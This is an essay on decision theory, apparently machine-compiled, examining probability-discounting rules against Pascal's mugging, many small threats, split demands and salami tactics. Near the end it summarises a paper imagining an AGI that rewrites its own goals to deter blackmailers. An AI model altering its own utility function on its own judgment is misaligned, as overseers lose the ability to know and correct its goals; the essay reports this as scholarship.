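# Many small threats against agents that ignore tiny probabilities

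## Threshold rules and the single improbable threat

An agent who follows a threshold rule makes choices under uncertainty by treating every probability below some cut-off, t, as zero. Philosophers also call this probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. The rule's attraction is that the agent need not act on a wild promise or threat merely because somebody claims the stakes are very large. It is easy to see how this protects the agent from a single threat, but much less clear how well it works when there are many threats, each too improbable to count, or when one person divides a large demand into small ones.

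The rule departs from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Call an option, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, a prospect. The utility of an outcome measures how much the agent prefers it to the alternatives, and the expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

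On this account, a rational agent chooses the prospect with the highest sum. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reviews two arguments for doing so. The first is that over many trials the average gain per trial is very likely to be close to the expected utility, so maximising expected utility is very likely the best policy. Kosonen points out that this depends on which gambles are offered, since there could be a series of 20 million offers in which the maximiser accepts every time and is almost certain to end up far worse off. The second argument is that, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms (Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity) chooses as if maximising expected utility.

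### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God, though the stakes in the mugger's threat are finite.

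*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue, with manageable numbers and a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and offers a magical reward in return. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. A reward of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore make the exchange exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, an expected gain of nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

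Suppose the stranger instead threatens to destroy 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10^18) unless he gets the wallet, and Pascal's credence that he can and will is again 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). Refusing loses 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days in expectation, while paying loses one. In general, if p is the probability of the harm when the agent refuses, q its probability when the agent pays, H the size of the harm and c what the agent loses by paying, an expected-utility maximiser pays whenever (p − q) × H is greater than c. If Pascal decides he was a thousand times too credulous, the stranger can make the threatened harm a thousand times worse, and the expected loss from refusing is again 100 days. As long as p − q stays above zero and does not shrink as fast as H grows, some threat is always large enough to make the agent pay.

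One can dispute the value of p − q. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusal should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. A third replied that someone who opens with an outrageous claim for profit is hardly a typical person. That is fair, but the argument works with any positive difference, however slight. Disputing p − q defeats it only if the two probabilities are equal or refusal is safer.

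Another response is that credence should fall as the stakes rise. Kosonen cites Peter Baumann, who holds that the probability should fall faster than the promised utility rises. Robin Hanson, as LessWrong summarises him, argued that only one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 could be in a position to decide the fate of that many others, so the prior probability of being that person should carry a penalty about as large as the stakes. Yudkowsky argued that the stakes can grow vastly faster than the probability shrinks, because on one formal version of Occam's razor the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of its shortest description, and 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description. He was worried about an artificial intelligence built to follow such a formula literally, with no instinct to dismiss the stranger. Hanson's penalty also has much less force if the stranger offers to prolong Pascal's own life,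 since, as Kosonen remarks, it is less surprising to have so much control over one's own future than over countless other people.

A third option is to deny that utilities can grow without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the classic axiom systems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, entail a bounded utility function, so those theorems do not strictly describe a maximiser who pays the stranger at any stakes. But if the bound is high enough, the maximiser still pays the stranger. Bounds also raise ethical problems. On Kosonen's account, if the value of lives saved has a ceiling, it is better to save some very large number of lives for certain than to save any larger number with a probability just short of one.

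Yudkowsky offered no solution. One of his guesses at why he would keep his five dollars was that he was ignoring sufficiently small probabilities.

### Naive discounting

Under the simplest threshold rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent lists the possible outcomes of a prospect with their probabilities and removes each outcome whose probability is below t. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the agent divides each of them by their total. This amounts to supposing that one of the non-negligible outcomes will occur. The agent then maximises expected utility as usual.

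Suppose t is 1 in 2 quadrillion, a figure the philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed. If Pascal refuses the threat, either nothing happens, with probability 1 − 10^-16, or he suffers the harm, with probability 10^-16. The harm's probability is below t, so he ignores that outcome and rescales the probability that nothing happens to one. Refusing then has an expected utility of zero, while paying has an expected utility of minus one day. Pascal therefore keeps his wallet, and the stranger gains nothing by raising the stakes, because H is no longer part of the calculation.

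Bostrom's Pascal gives a probability of 1 in a quadrillion to the mugger having magic powers, which is above Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. The threat falls below the threshold only because Pascal also doubts that the mugger will keep his word. Threats at or just above the threshold still count in full. Averting a threat against 10^18 happy days is worth 500 days at a probability of exactly 1 in 2 quadrillion, but nothing at a slightly lower probability. Kosonen credits Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas with the point that no threshold t rules out all and only the objectionable choices, though a vague threshold may soften the jump.

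Naive discounting has two further defects. The first is that it depends on what the agent counts as one outcome. If Pascal describes the future in enough detail, down to the minute each thing happens, every outcome is improbable enough to ignore. Treating outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them mostly fixes this, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring possibilities unavoidably makes an agent's choices depend on how the agent divides up those possibilities.

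The other defect of naive discounting is that it violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in some. Kosonen compares a prospect that pays $1,000,000 in one very improbable state, and otherwise nothing, with a prospect that pays nothing in any state. A naive discounter is indifferent between them, even though the first dominates the second. Similarly, if the stranger asked Pascal only for a nod, and nodding had no downside, a naive discounter in Pascal's place would still have no reason to nod. Theorists have since built more careful threshold rules to avoid this, but naive discounting is enough to show how ignoring tiny probabilities protects an agent against an improbable threat.

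### Where to put the threshold

In a letter of 1713, Bernoulli described a gambling problem now called the St. Petersburg paradox. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. A win on the first flip contributes ½ × $2 to the expected value, a win on the second contributes ¼ × $4, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible game lengths adds one dollar, so the expected value is infinite, yet nobody would pay very much to play. Bernoulli's answer was that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

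He did not specify how small a probability must be to be ignored. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the probability that a 56-year-old man will die within the next day, something reasonable people ignore. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chance that a man of 47 dies within 24 hours and the chance that a man of 37 does. He thought this difference would worry nobody. Monton sets his threshold at 1 in 2 quadrillion because he regards a run of fifty or so tails in a row as too unlikely to matter. He also holds that the threshold is subjective within reason, so different people may properly have different ones. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds the weaker view that rationality permits an agent to ignore small probabilities but does not require it.

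A naive discounter with Buffon's threshold ignores every game longer than 13 flips and values the St. Petersburg game at about $13. Condorcet's threshold gives about $17 and Monton's about $50. None of these prices is absurd. The choice of threshold matters more for threats, because Buffon's threshold is some 200 billion times higher than Monton's, and many ordinary dangers have probabilities between the two.

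In practice, people seem to ignore even larger probabilities. In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer asked experimental subjects what they would pay for versions of the game cut off after different numbers of flips. They offered the same amount for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row, so he infers that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. In two follow-up studies, the offers stopped changing even earlier, at around 1 in 16. The inference assumes that the subjects still valued extra money at the level of the top prizes, which seems reasonable for sums of 16 euros or so. But these were small gains in a laboratory, and it would be rash to conclude that the same people would ignore a 1 in 64 chance of being killed.

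### One risk at a time, or all together

Threshold rules, as described so far, don't specify which probability the agent should compare with the threshold. Suppose a driver finds seat belts slightly uncomfortable. On any one trip, there is a 1 in a million chance of a crash in which the belt would save her life, and she will make 50,000 trips, about two a day for most of a lifetime. If she applies Buffon's threshold to each trip on its own (separate application), the risk is a hundred times too small to count, so she never buckles up. With the same evidence and threshold, she could instead combine the trips first (pooled application). The total risk, meaning the probability that at least one of the crashes happens, is then nearly 5 per cent, about 500 times the threshold.

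The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used the habit of wearing a seat belt as evidence that people make sacrifices for the sake of very small probabilities. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats the belt as a means of reducing an overall risk, and disputes that the habit justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff. The driver's case at least partly supports this view, since a person who buckles up may be consistently ignoring tiny probabilities while considering the combined risk of all her trips.

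Naive discounting, as defined above, does not decide between the two either, because the agent can apply it to one trip or to a lifetime of trips. An agent might also put two strangers' threats into one prospect and group outcomes by how bad they are. If the threatened harms are equally bad, this agent will add most of their probabilities together. If the harms differ slightly in size, the agent will list them as separate outcomes and may discard both. It is hard to believe that whether the agent ignores the threats should depend on such a slight difference in what the strangers say.

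An agent facing many small risks can lose in three ways. One is accumulated harm. A driver who never wears a seat belt ignores the small risk on each trip, but the risks add up, and eventually a crash may kill her, even though nobody has demanded anything from her or profited from her policy.

Paying a threatener is a different kind of loss, in which somebody exploits the agent's concern about a harm. The agent's exposure is measured by leverage, the most the agent would pay to have the threat withdrawn. In the mugging, the stranger has leverage of 100 happy days over an expected-utility maximiser and none over a naive discounter. The two disagree about whether paying is a mistake, since the maximiser considers one day a bargain. The bargain looks bad partly because it can recur. As one of Yudkowsky's readers complained, once word gets around, anyone can make the same demand by inventing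 a large enough number. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue from this worry, with a friend trying to help Pascal make plans to avoid future muggings.

In a money pump, the agent accepts a series of offers that each look attractive at the time, and ends up having paid for something it could have kept for free. This requires no threat, and the loss is certain, whereas accumulated harm depends on luck. Kosonen argues that threshold rules make agents vulnerable to money pumps because mixing gambles together can push the probabilities of their outcomes below the cut-off, so that the agent values the mixture differently from its parts.

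Avoiding one of these losses does not guarantee avoiding the others. The driver's policy gives a threatener with a one-in-a-million threat no leverage, but it also leaves her without a seat belt. Pooling the risks would make her buckle up, but it may also give the threateners their leverage back. Six strangers like Pascal's, each with an independent 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of carrying out his threat, pose a total risk of about 6 in 10 quadrillion, which is above Monton's threshold. An agent who could safely refuse any one of them must decide whether to treat six refusals as six negligible risks or as one risk that is not negligible.

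## Many independent threateners against an agent that judges each threat alone

The total risk from six such strangers is still far too small to worry anybody. With enough strangers the total becomes worrying, and an agent who compares each threat with the threshold separately has no way of noticing. Suppose n strangers each make a threat, and let p be the probability that any one of them carries it out if the agent refuses. Suppose also that the threats are independent, so that learning whether one stranger has acted does not change the probability that another will. (This is an assumption about the threats, and has nothing to do with the Independence axiom of expected utility theory.)

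Each stranger does nothing with probability 1 − p. Since the threats are independent, the probability that two strangers both do nothing is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability that all n do nothing is (1 − p)^n. In every remaining case at least one of them acts, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

While the total probability is small, it is close to n × p, and each new threat adds almost its full probability. Later threats add less, because another threatener may already have acted.

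Suppose an agent uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and each threat has a probability p of 1 in 20,000 of being carried out. Two threats pose a total risk of 0.0000999975, just under the threshold. A third raises the total to about 0.00015, or about 1.5 times the threshold. The chance that at least one threatener acts reaches one half when (1 − p)^n = ½, which gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p), or about 13,863 threats. At one threat a day, an agent that refuses every threatener because each risk is too small to matter has an even chance of suffering the harm within about 38 years.

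With a lower threshold it takes much longer. The probability of 51 tails in a row is 1/2^51, or about 1 in 2.25 quadrillion, which is slightly below Monton's threshold. The combined probability of two such threats exceeds the threshold, but an even chance that somebody acts requires about 1.6 quadrillion of them. If each of eight billion people made one such threat every day, reaching that number would take more than 500 years. A defender of Monton's threshold can therefore say that the problem will never arise in practice, which may be true but is a weak defence of a principle of rationality. Kosonen rejects the long-run argument for maximising expected utility because such principles should hold even in outlandish hypothetical cases. There is little reason to exempt a threshold rule from that standard.

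### Refusing everyone and paying everyone

Suppose each stranger demands 10 and threatens a harm of 1,000,000, in the same units. Paying a stranger is certain to prevent that stranger's harm, and if several strangers act, their harms add up. At a probability of 1 in 20,000, refusing a threat carries an expected loss of 50, while paying loses 10, so an expected-utility maximiser pays everyone. An agent who applies Buffon's threshold to each threat separately refuses everyone.

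| Number of threats | Total risk if the agent refuses | Cost of paying everyone | Average loss from refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | about 1 in 6,667 | 30 | 150 |
| 13,863 | 50% | 138,630 | 693,150 |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

With three threats, the refuser almost certainly comes out ahead by 30. With up to 13,862 threats, the refuser is more likely than not to lose nothing. With 100,000, the refuser has only about a 4 per cent chance of doing at least as well as the payer, because that happens only if at most one of the strangers acts.

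The objection to refusing doesn't depend on the averages in the last column, which may not persuade someone who rejects expected utility theory. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues for ignoring tiny probabilities on the ground that maximisers can "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". An agent who refuses 100,000 of these threats will, with high probability, needlessly suffer a very large loss that a much smaller sum would have prevented. If Monton's objection counts against maximising expected utility, it counts equally against applying a threshold to each threat alone. The refuser also can't dismiss the total risk as negligible, since a probability of 50 or 99 per cent is above anyone's threshold.

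Whether an expected-utility maximiser would pay depends on the size of the harm. At a probability of 1/2^51, a harm of 1,000,000 is an expected loss of less than a billionth of a unit, so the maximiser refuses too. Paying all 1.6 quadrillion strangers would cost about 16 quadrillion to remove an even chance of losing a million or so. Paying is worthwhile only if each harm exceeds about 22.5 quadrillion. By the maximiser's standard, then, an agent with Monton's threshold is wrong to refuse only when the threatened harms are on the scale of Pascal's mugging. An agent with Buffon's threshold can be wrong to refuse when the harms are much more ordinary.

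The comparison also changes if the harm can happen only once, as when every stranger threatens to kill the agent. If death counts as a loss of 1,000,000, the refuser can lose at most that much, however many strangers act. Paying everyone becomes the worse policy once there are more than about 99,300 strangers, because the payments total more than the refuser's average loss.

### Who gains from the refusals

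The refuser suffers accumulated harm, the same kind of loss that a driver without a seat belt risks. It would be odd to call this exploitation, which normally means that somebody gains from the victim's disposition to choose badly. The strangers collect nothing, and those who carry out their threats presumably spend some effort doing so. The word could be stretched to cover any policy that leaves an agent worse off than a cheap alternative would, but it would then also cover an uninsured householder whose roof blows off. Nor is this a money pump, because the loss is not certain. The refuser's chance of escaping harm, (1 − p)^n, never reaches zero.

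A rival who wants the harm for its own sake can still benefit from the agent's refusal, though, because the rival doesn't care whether the agent pays. If the rival made a single attempt with an even chance of success, the agent would spend heavily on protection. If the rival instead makes 13,863 independent attempts with a 1 in 20,000 chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about even, but the agent spends nothing, even if the rival announces each attempt in advance and offers to call it off for 10.

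Someone might also pay the agent a small amount to take on each risk. Suppose a firm has many independent hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of costing 1,000,000. A break-even insurer would charge 50 to cover each one. The agent ignores the risk, so it will cover each hazard for 1. After 13,863 contracts, the agent has earned 13,863, and the firm has paid 679,287 less than the insurer would have charged. There is still an even chance that nothing has gone wrong and the agent is ahead.

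If the contracts continue, the agent loses even that defence. At about 184,200 contracts, the probability that it escapes every harm falls below its own threshold of 1 in 10,000. The agent must then ignore the possibility of escape and regard at least one harm as certain. One harm is a loss of 1,000,000, and the contracts have brought in only 184,200. The agent saw each contract as a riskless gain, but it must regard the contracts together as a sure loss. A defender of the threshold rule could object that the loss is only very nearly certain, but that objection relies on a probability the rule tells the agent to ignore. A better reply is that the agent should have judged the contracts as a series, which means no longer applying the rule to each contract separately.

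Kosonen describes a similar trade in which many people share the risk. Someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will very probably hit someone. If each person ignores the risk, the shot is better for each of them. Kosonen concludes that anyone who discounts small probabilities should deny that an option that gives each person better prospects is always better overall. The agent with the insurance contracts can't give quite the same answer, because one person bears all the risks.

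### Threats that depend on the same fact

All of these totals assume independence. Without it, the individual probabilities fix the total risk only within limits:

the largest single probability ≤ total risk ≤ the sum of the probabilities (or 1, if the sum is greater).

The total is at least the largest single probability, because whenever that stranger acts, at least one stranger has acted. It is at most the sum of the probabilities, because the sum includes every case in which anyone acts and may count some of them more than once. If all n strangers have the same probability p, the total is p when they all act together or not at all, and n × p when no two of them can both act (as long as n × p is at most 1). For 13,863 threats of 1 in 20,000, the total risk is therefore between 1 in 20,000 and 69 per cent, or between half of Buffon's threshold and nearly 7,000 times the threshold.

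Barrington describes an extreme case. The threshold is one in a million, and there are a million possible states of the world, each with a probability just below that. Only one state can be actual, so the probabilities add up, in his example to 99.9 per cent. In every one of these states, one option leads to a hellish life and the other to a heavenly one. An agent who applies the threshold to states ignores them all, so they give it no reason to prefer the heavenly life. Barrington gives each state a slightly different outcome to stop the agent from lumping them together. With a million independent threats of the same probability, the chance of at least one harm would be only about 63 per cent, since some of the harms would coincide. He grants in a note that an agent could avoid the problem by considering the probability of the outcome instead of the probability of each state, though he finds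 it unclear how such a theory would still ignore tiny chances.

Pascal's muggers are probably much nearer the lower limit. Suppose every stranger claims the same magical power, and the agent thinks there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the power exists. If it does exist, each stranger will use it against a refuser with probability ¼, independently of the others. The probability of any one threat is again 1 in 20,000. But nobody can act unless the power exists, so the total risk can never exceed 1 in 5,000, however many strangers arrive. In general, if m is the probability of the fact on which all the threats depend,

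total risk = m × (1 − (1 − p/m)^n).

Two threats now pose a total risk of about 1 in 11,400, and three a risk of about 1 in 8,650. The third threat still takes the total over Buffon's threshold, but the total hardly rises after that. If the agent thought the power less likely, say 1 in 12,000, no number of threats could take the total over the threshold, so it would make no difference to the refuser whether the threshold applied to each threat or to all of them together.

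Correlation gives the maximiser no such relief, at least when all the strangers make their demands at once, because it does not change the average loss. If the power exists, about a quarter of the 13,863 strangers will use it, and an agent that refuses will lose roughly 3.5 billion. Multiplied by the 1 in 5,000 chance that the power exists, this gives the same expected loss as before, 693,150. The maximiser therefore still pays 138,630, although there is a 4,999 in 5,000 chance that the money buys nothing.

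The result is different if the strangers come one at a time and the agent can see whether each refused stranger acts. After ten refusals without harm, the probability that the power exists falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 89,000, and the probability that the next threat is carried out if refused is about 1 in 355,000. If a stranger does act, the agent knows the power is real and should pay from then on. An agent that refuses until somebody acts and then pays everyone loses less than 230 on average over 13,863 threats, because it loses anything only if the power exists, and then suffers the harm only once. Even a maximiser should prefer this to paying 138,630, provided it would survive the first harm. With independent threats, the policy has no such advantage, because the agent learns nothing about later threats from earlier refusals.

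### Filling the alley with muggers

In Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger brings colleagues. Pascal remarks that two scenarios which bend the laws of the universe are not independent, even if they bend the laws in different ways. This seems right, because anyone who accepts that one stranger has powers from the Seventh Dimension has already accepted most of what made the second stranger hard to believe.

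The colleagues arrive because Pascal has found a way of resisting a single mugger. He lets his credence fall as the promised reward grows, so that the chance of actually receiving x days of bliss is

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

No promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day in expectation. Pascal also has to guess how much the mugger will promise, and gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2^x. The mugger now introduces his Boss. Whenever he would promise x days, she will have 2^x others silently promise the same. The 2^x muggers cancel the 1/2^x probability, so each possible value of x adds an amount to the expected reward that approaches a millionth of a day as x grows. There are infinitely many such values, so the expected reward is infinite. Pascal finds the story about the Boss so unlikely that he divides the expected reward by 1,000 quadrillion, but the result is still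 infinite.

Applying Buffon's threshold to each mugger separately would keep an agent safe here. On Pascal's formula, even one day of bliss has a probability of only about 1 in a billion, so the agent would ignore every mugger, however many the Boss sent. The case also shows that assuming independence can badly mislead someone who combines the probabilities. If the promise is 30 days, the Boss adds about a billion muggers, and on Pascal's credences the chance that at least one of them delivers would be about 65 per cent if they were independent. Nobody would believe that, because we doubt that there are any magicians at all, and so a billion people who boast of magical powers are hardly more likely to include a real one than a thousand are.

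Hiller and Hasan solve the problem by weighing the possible rewards for refusing against those for paying. They don't rely on dependence or on a threshold, which they consider irrational. In their dialogue, a stranger points out that there may be other muggers in the alley with agendas of their own, including one who will give Pascal the same bliss because he refused the first. This is a version of the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, that some other god might reward disbelief. The first mugger tricked Pascal by drawing attention only to the rewards for paying. For every remote reward that Pascal might get by paying, there is an equally probable and equally large one that he might get by refusing. The two sets of possibilities cancel, so he keeps his wallet.

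In the earlier formula, Hiller and Hasan claim that p − q is zero, where q is the probability of the outcome if the agent makes the other choice. If they are right, the number of muggers doesn't matter, since a thousand times zero is still zero. A threshold rule doesn't guarantee this, because small positive risks add up. But the probabilities must cancel exactly. Yudkowsky warned in *Pascal's Mugging* that if they did not quite cancel, the tiny differences would completely dominate the decisions of an artificial intelligence that calculated them all. Hiller and Hasan reply in effect that Pascal has no reason to think either probability is greater. They also argue that the demand is evidence against the mugger's claim, since a being with such powers would be unlikely to want a wallet.

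Hiller and Hasan's argument does not extend to the 1 in 20,000 threats, and they don't intend it to. If a stranger with an ordinary weapon is more likely to use it on somebody who refuses, there is no equally likely stranger who will use it on somebody who pays. Their Pascal therefore steps away from the mugger to lower his chance of being knocked out, and he takes into account the small contribution that a frivolous drive makes to climate change. On their view, the agent should count all 13,863 ordinary threats and none of the magical ones.

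### Whether refusal keeps threateners away

So far the same number of strangers has turned up whatever the agent does. People who make threats for money, however, have less reason to approach someone who never pays. If n_R strangers threaten a refuser and n_P threaten a payer, refusing everyone costs n_R × p × H on average, where H is the harm, and paying everyone costs n_P × c, where c is the demand. Refusal is then the better policy, even for a maximiser, whenever

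n_R / n_P < c / (p × H).

With a demand of 10 and an average harm of 50, the right-hand side is one fifth. If 13,863 strangers would threaten an agent that pays, refusing is better on average as long as it deters enough of them to leave 2,772 or fewer. With 2,772 threateners, the refuser still runs a total risk of about 13 per cent.

Russell describes a gang that preys specifically on expected-utility maximisers, which suggests that a reputation for paying increases the number of muggers. When Pascal and his friend Arnauld plan for future muggings, they ask how far Pascal should trust his own estimates of tiny probabilities, but not how the plan would affect the number of muggers. In their first model, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and half a 10^-20 chance, and Pascal can't tell which is which. He should therefore use the average, about 5 × 10^-17, whatever his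 impression of a particular mugger. If a mugger offers a 50 per cent expected return on Pascal's own estimate, Pascal should refuse when the mugger seems to be the more honest kind, because the offer is really worth about 0.75 against a price of 1. He should accept when the mugger seems to be the less honest kind, because the offer is then worth more than 7,500.

A more realistic model, in which Pascal's impressions carry some information, also has the odd result that he is most willing to deal with the muggers who look least trustworthy. In this model he divides an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, so he turns down a hundredfold expected return but still accepts a thousandfold one. Allowing for error therefore means that muggers must promise Pascal more, but it doesn't stop them from mugging him. This doesn't show how well threshold rules work, because Pascal maximises expected utility throughout,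 as he does in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an artificial general intelligence that expects blackmailers to threaten the things it values. To deter them, it changes its own goals so that it would consider giving in to blackmail enormously bad, and does so in a way that convinces potential blackmailers. The change serves its old goals by reducing the blackmail it faces. This works only if others can at least partly observe what the system values. A reputation for refusing might achieve something similar, but Miller et al. caution that reputation is not always enough when the short-term gain from breaking one's word is large.

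A threshold rule could serve as a commitment of this kind if people knew that the agent followed it, but it would discourage only some of them. A rival who wants the harm doesn't care about payment, and a stranger who has never heard of the agent can't respond to its reputation. Someone who hopes to frighten other victims may have a reason to make an example of an agent who refuses, which would raise p. The strangers who still make threats are therefore likely to be more dangerous than those who stay away, and an agent who still assigns each of them the old probability of 1 in 20,000 will underestimate the risk.

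Publicising the threshold also gives people who want money a reason to make their threats more credible. An agent with Buffon's threshold would ignore a threat with a probability of 1 in 20,000, but would pay up to 100 to have the same threat withdrawn if its probability were 1 in 10,000. A stranger who wants 10 could therefore get it by doubling the probability, perhaps by showing the agent a weapon.

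## One threatener who splits a demand into small pieces

A stranger who has no weapon to show might instead try to get round the threshold by dividing his demand or threat. He can ask for the money in instalments, ask for a series of concessions that each expose the agent to a small risk, or describe one punishment as a thousand different ones. The small concessions work very well against an agent that judges each risk alone. Instalments get him nothing from such an agent, and rewording the punishment loses him whatever leverage he had.

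### Payment in instalments

Suppose the stranger wants 10 and threatens to blow up the agent's house, a loss of 1,000,000. The agent thinks there is a 1 in 16,000 chance that he has a bomb and, if he has one, a four in five chance that he will use it when somebody refuses him. Refusing therefore carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing the house, and an agent that ignores chances below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 refuses. The stranger then asks for 1 a day for ten days, repeating the threat each day.

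All ten threats depend on the same bomb, so the total risk from ten refusals can't exceed 1 in 16,000, which is still below the threshold. The agent therefore refuses every instalment, whether it compares the threats with the threshold separately or together. Asking for smaller sums doesn't help the stranger, because the agent ignores only improbable outcomes, and a payment of 1 is a certain loss. The stranger collects nothing, and the agent runs only slightly more risk than it did by refusing the whole sum.

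Instalments work better against an expected-utility maximiser. Each day it compares a payment of 1 with an expected loss of 50, and pays. After 63 days it has paid more than the 62.5 it would have lost on average by refusing every demand, however many there were. If it had known how long the demands would go on, it would have refused from the start.

The stranger can also divide the punishment. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling points out that a threat is more credible as a series of smaller threats, because the threatener can carry out the first few as a lesson. A recipient of foreign aid may not believe that the donor will end the whole programme, which would hurt both sides, but it will believe in small cuts for small misuses of funds once it has suffered a few. Similarly, a stranger who broke one window for each missed instalment would soon get his money.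 By then, however, the probability of another broken window would be far above anyone's threshold for ignoring it. Pascal's mugger could use this method only if he first demonstrated his magic on a small scale.

### Concessions that each carry a small risk

Suppose a firm with Buffon's threshold has a rival who asks for one of its confidential files each day. If the firm refuses, the rival will certainly lodge a complaint that costs the firm 1 to answer. Each file has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of containing something that lets the rival ruin the firm, a loss of 1,000,000 that can happen only once. An expected-utility maximiser would count that risk as an expected loss of 50 and refuse. The firm ignores the risk because its probability is below the threshold, so it hands over a file each day to avoid losing 1.

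By the formula for independent threats, the total risk of ruin passes the threshold with the third file. It is about 0.5 per cent after 100 files, 4.9 per cent after 1,000 and 63 per cent after 20,000. In the first 1,000 days, the firm avoids complaints worth 1,000 but takes on an average loss of nearly 49,000. The rival succeeds only because he asks for the files one by one. If he had demanded all 1,000 at once, and threatened to make all 1,000 complaints otherwise, the firm would have refused, since it doesn't ignore a 4.9 per cent chance of ruin.

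This is exploitation in the ordinary sense, because the rival gets something he wants at every step while the firm bears the accumulated risk, even if no file ever ruins it. He can threaten a small, believable nuisance rather than an enormous harm like Pascal's mugger's, because the firm will accept a risk it counts as zero to avoid it.

The nuisance can itself be unlikely. In *Some problems with neglecting small probabilities*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) describes an offer that gives a penny with a probability of 1.1 times the threshold and a year of torture with a probability of 0.9 times the threshold. An agent that ignores everything below the threshold ought to accept, because it counts the penny and ignores the torture. Pruss objects that the two probabilities differ by only a fifth of the threshold, which the agent should presumably also ignore. On the same reasoning, the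 firm would accept a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of ruin to avoid a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of losing a penny. Pruss suggests that reducing small probabilities gradually, instead of cutting them off sharply, might remove this absurdity. But as long as some probabilities still counted for nothing, the rival could succeed by asking for less at a time.

A series of small concessions can also trap an expected-utility maximiser if the prize grows at each step. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by another 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that the ticket works is less than 1 in 10^21.

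A maximiser who values every extra year equally accepts all 50,000 tickets. A naive discounter with Buffon's threshold accepts 9,205 and refuses the next, which has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of working. The threshold stops the devil because each ticket's probability already includes all the earlier cuts, but it stops him far too late, after the agent has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death.

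### Schelling on salami tactics

In politics and military strategy, the rival's method is called "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his opponents by getting them to abandon more and more of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling is sure that a child invented the tactic. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before. Then he wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

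Schelling explains that nobody can define a commitment in every detail, and no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Some trespasses are therefore always too small to trigger the commitment. An adversary can start with one of these, call it an accident if he meets resistance, and go further if he doesn't. *Credible Commitments* describes how the Soviet Union might take West Berlin this way. The Soviets would send a division to keep order after some border clashes, then close the corridor to the city, then let the East Germans offer to supply it, and it would never be clear that an invasion had begun.

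Schelling's threshold is a level of provocation, whereas the firm's is a probability. His defender also knows that small trespasses matter, but tolerates them because responding would be burdensome or embarrassing. The firm sees no harm in them, so it is even easier to exploit.

Schelling notes that salami tactics do not always work. The Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time, until the United States stopped tolerating them. The best defence is a clearly identifiable and fully reliable trip-wire. A country that can't arrange one may get some of the same protection from an occasional booby trap placed at random, or from a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably.

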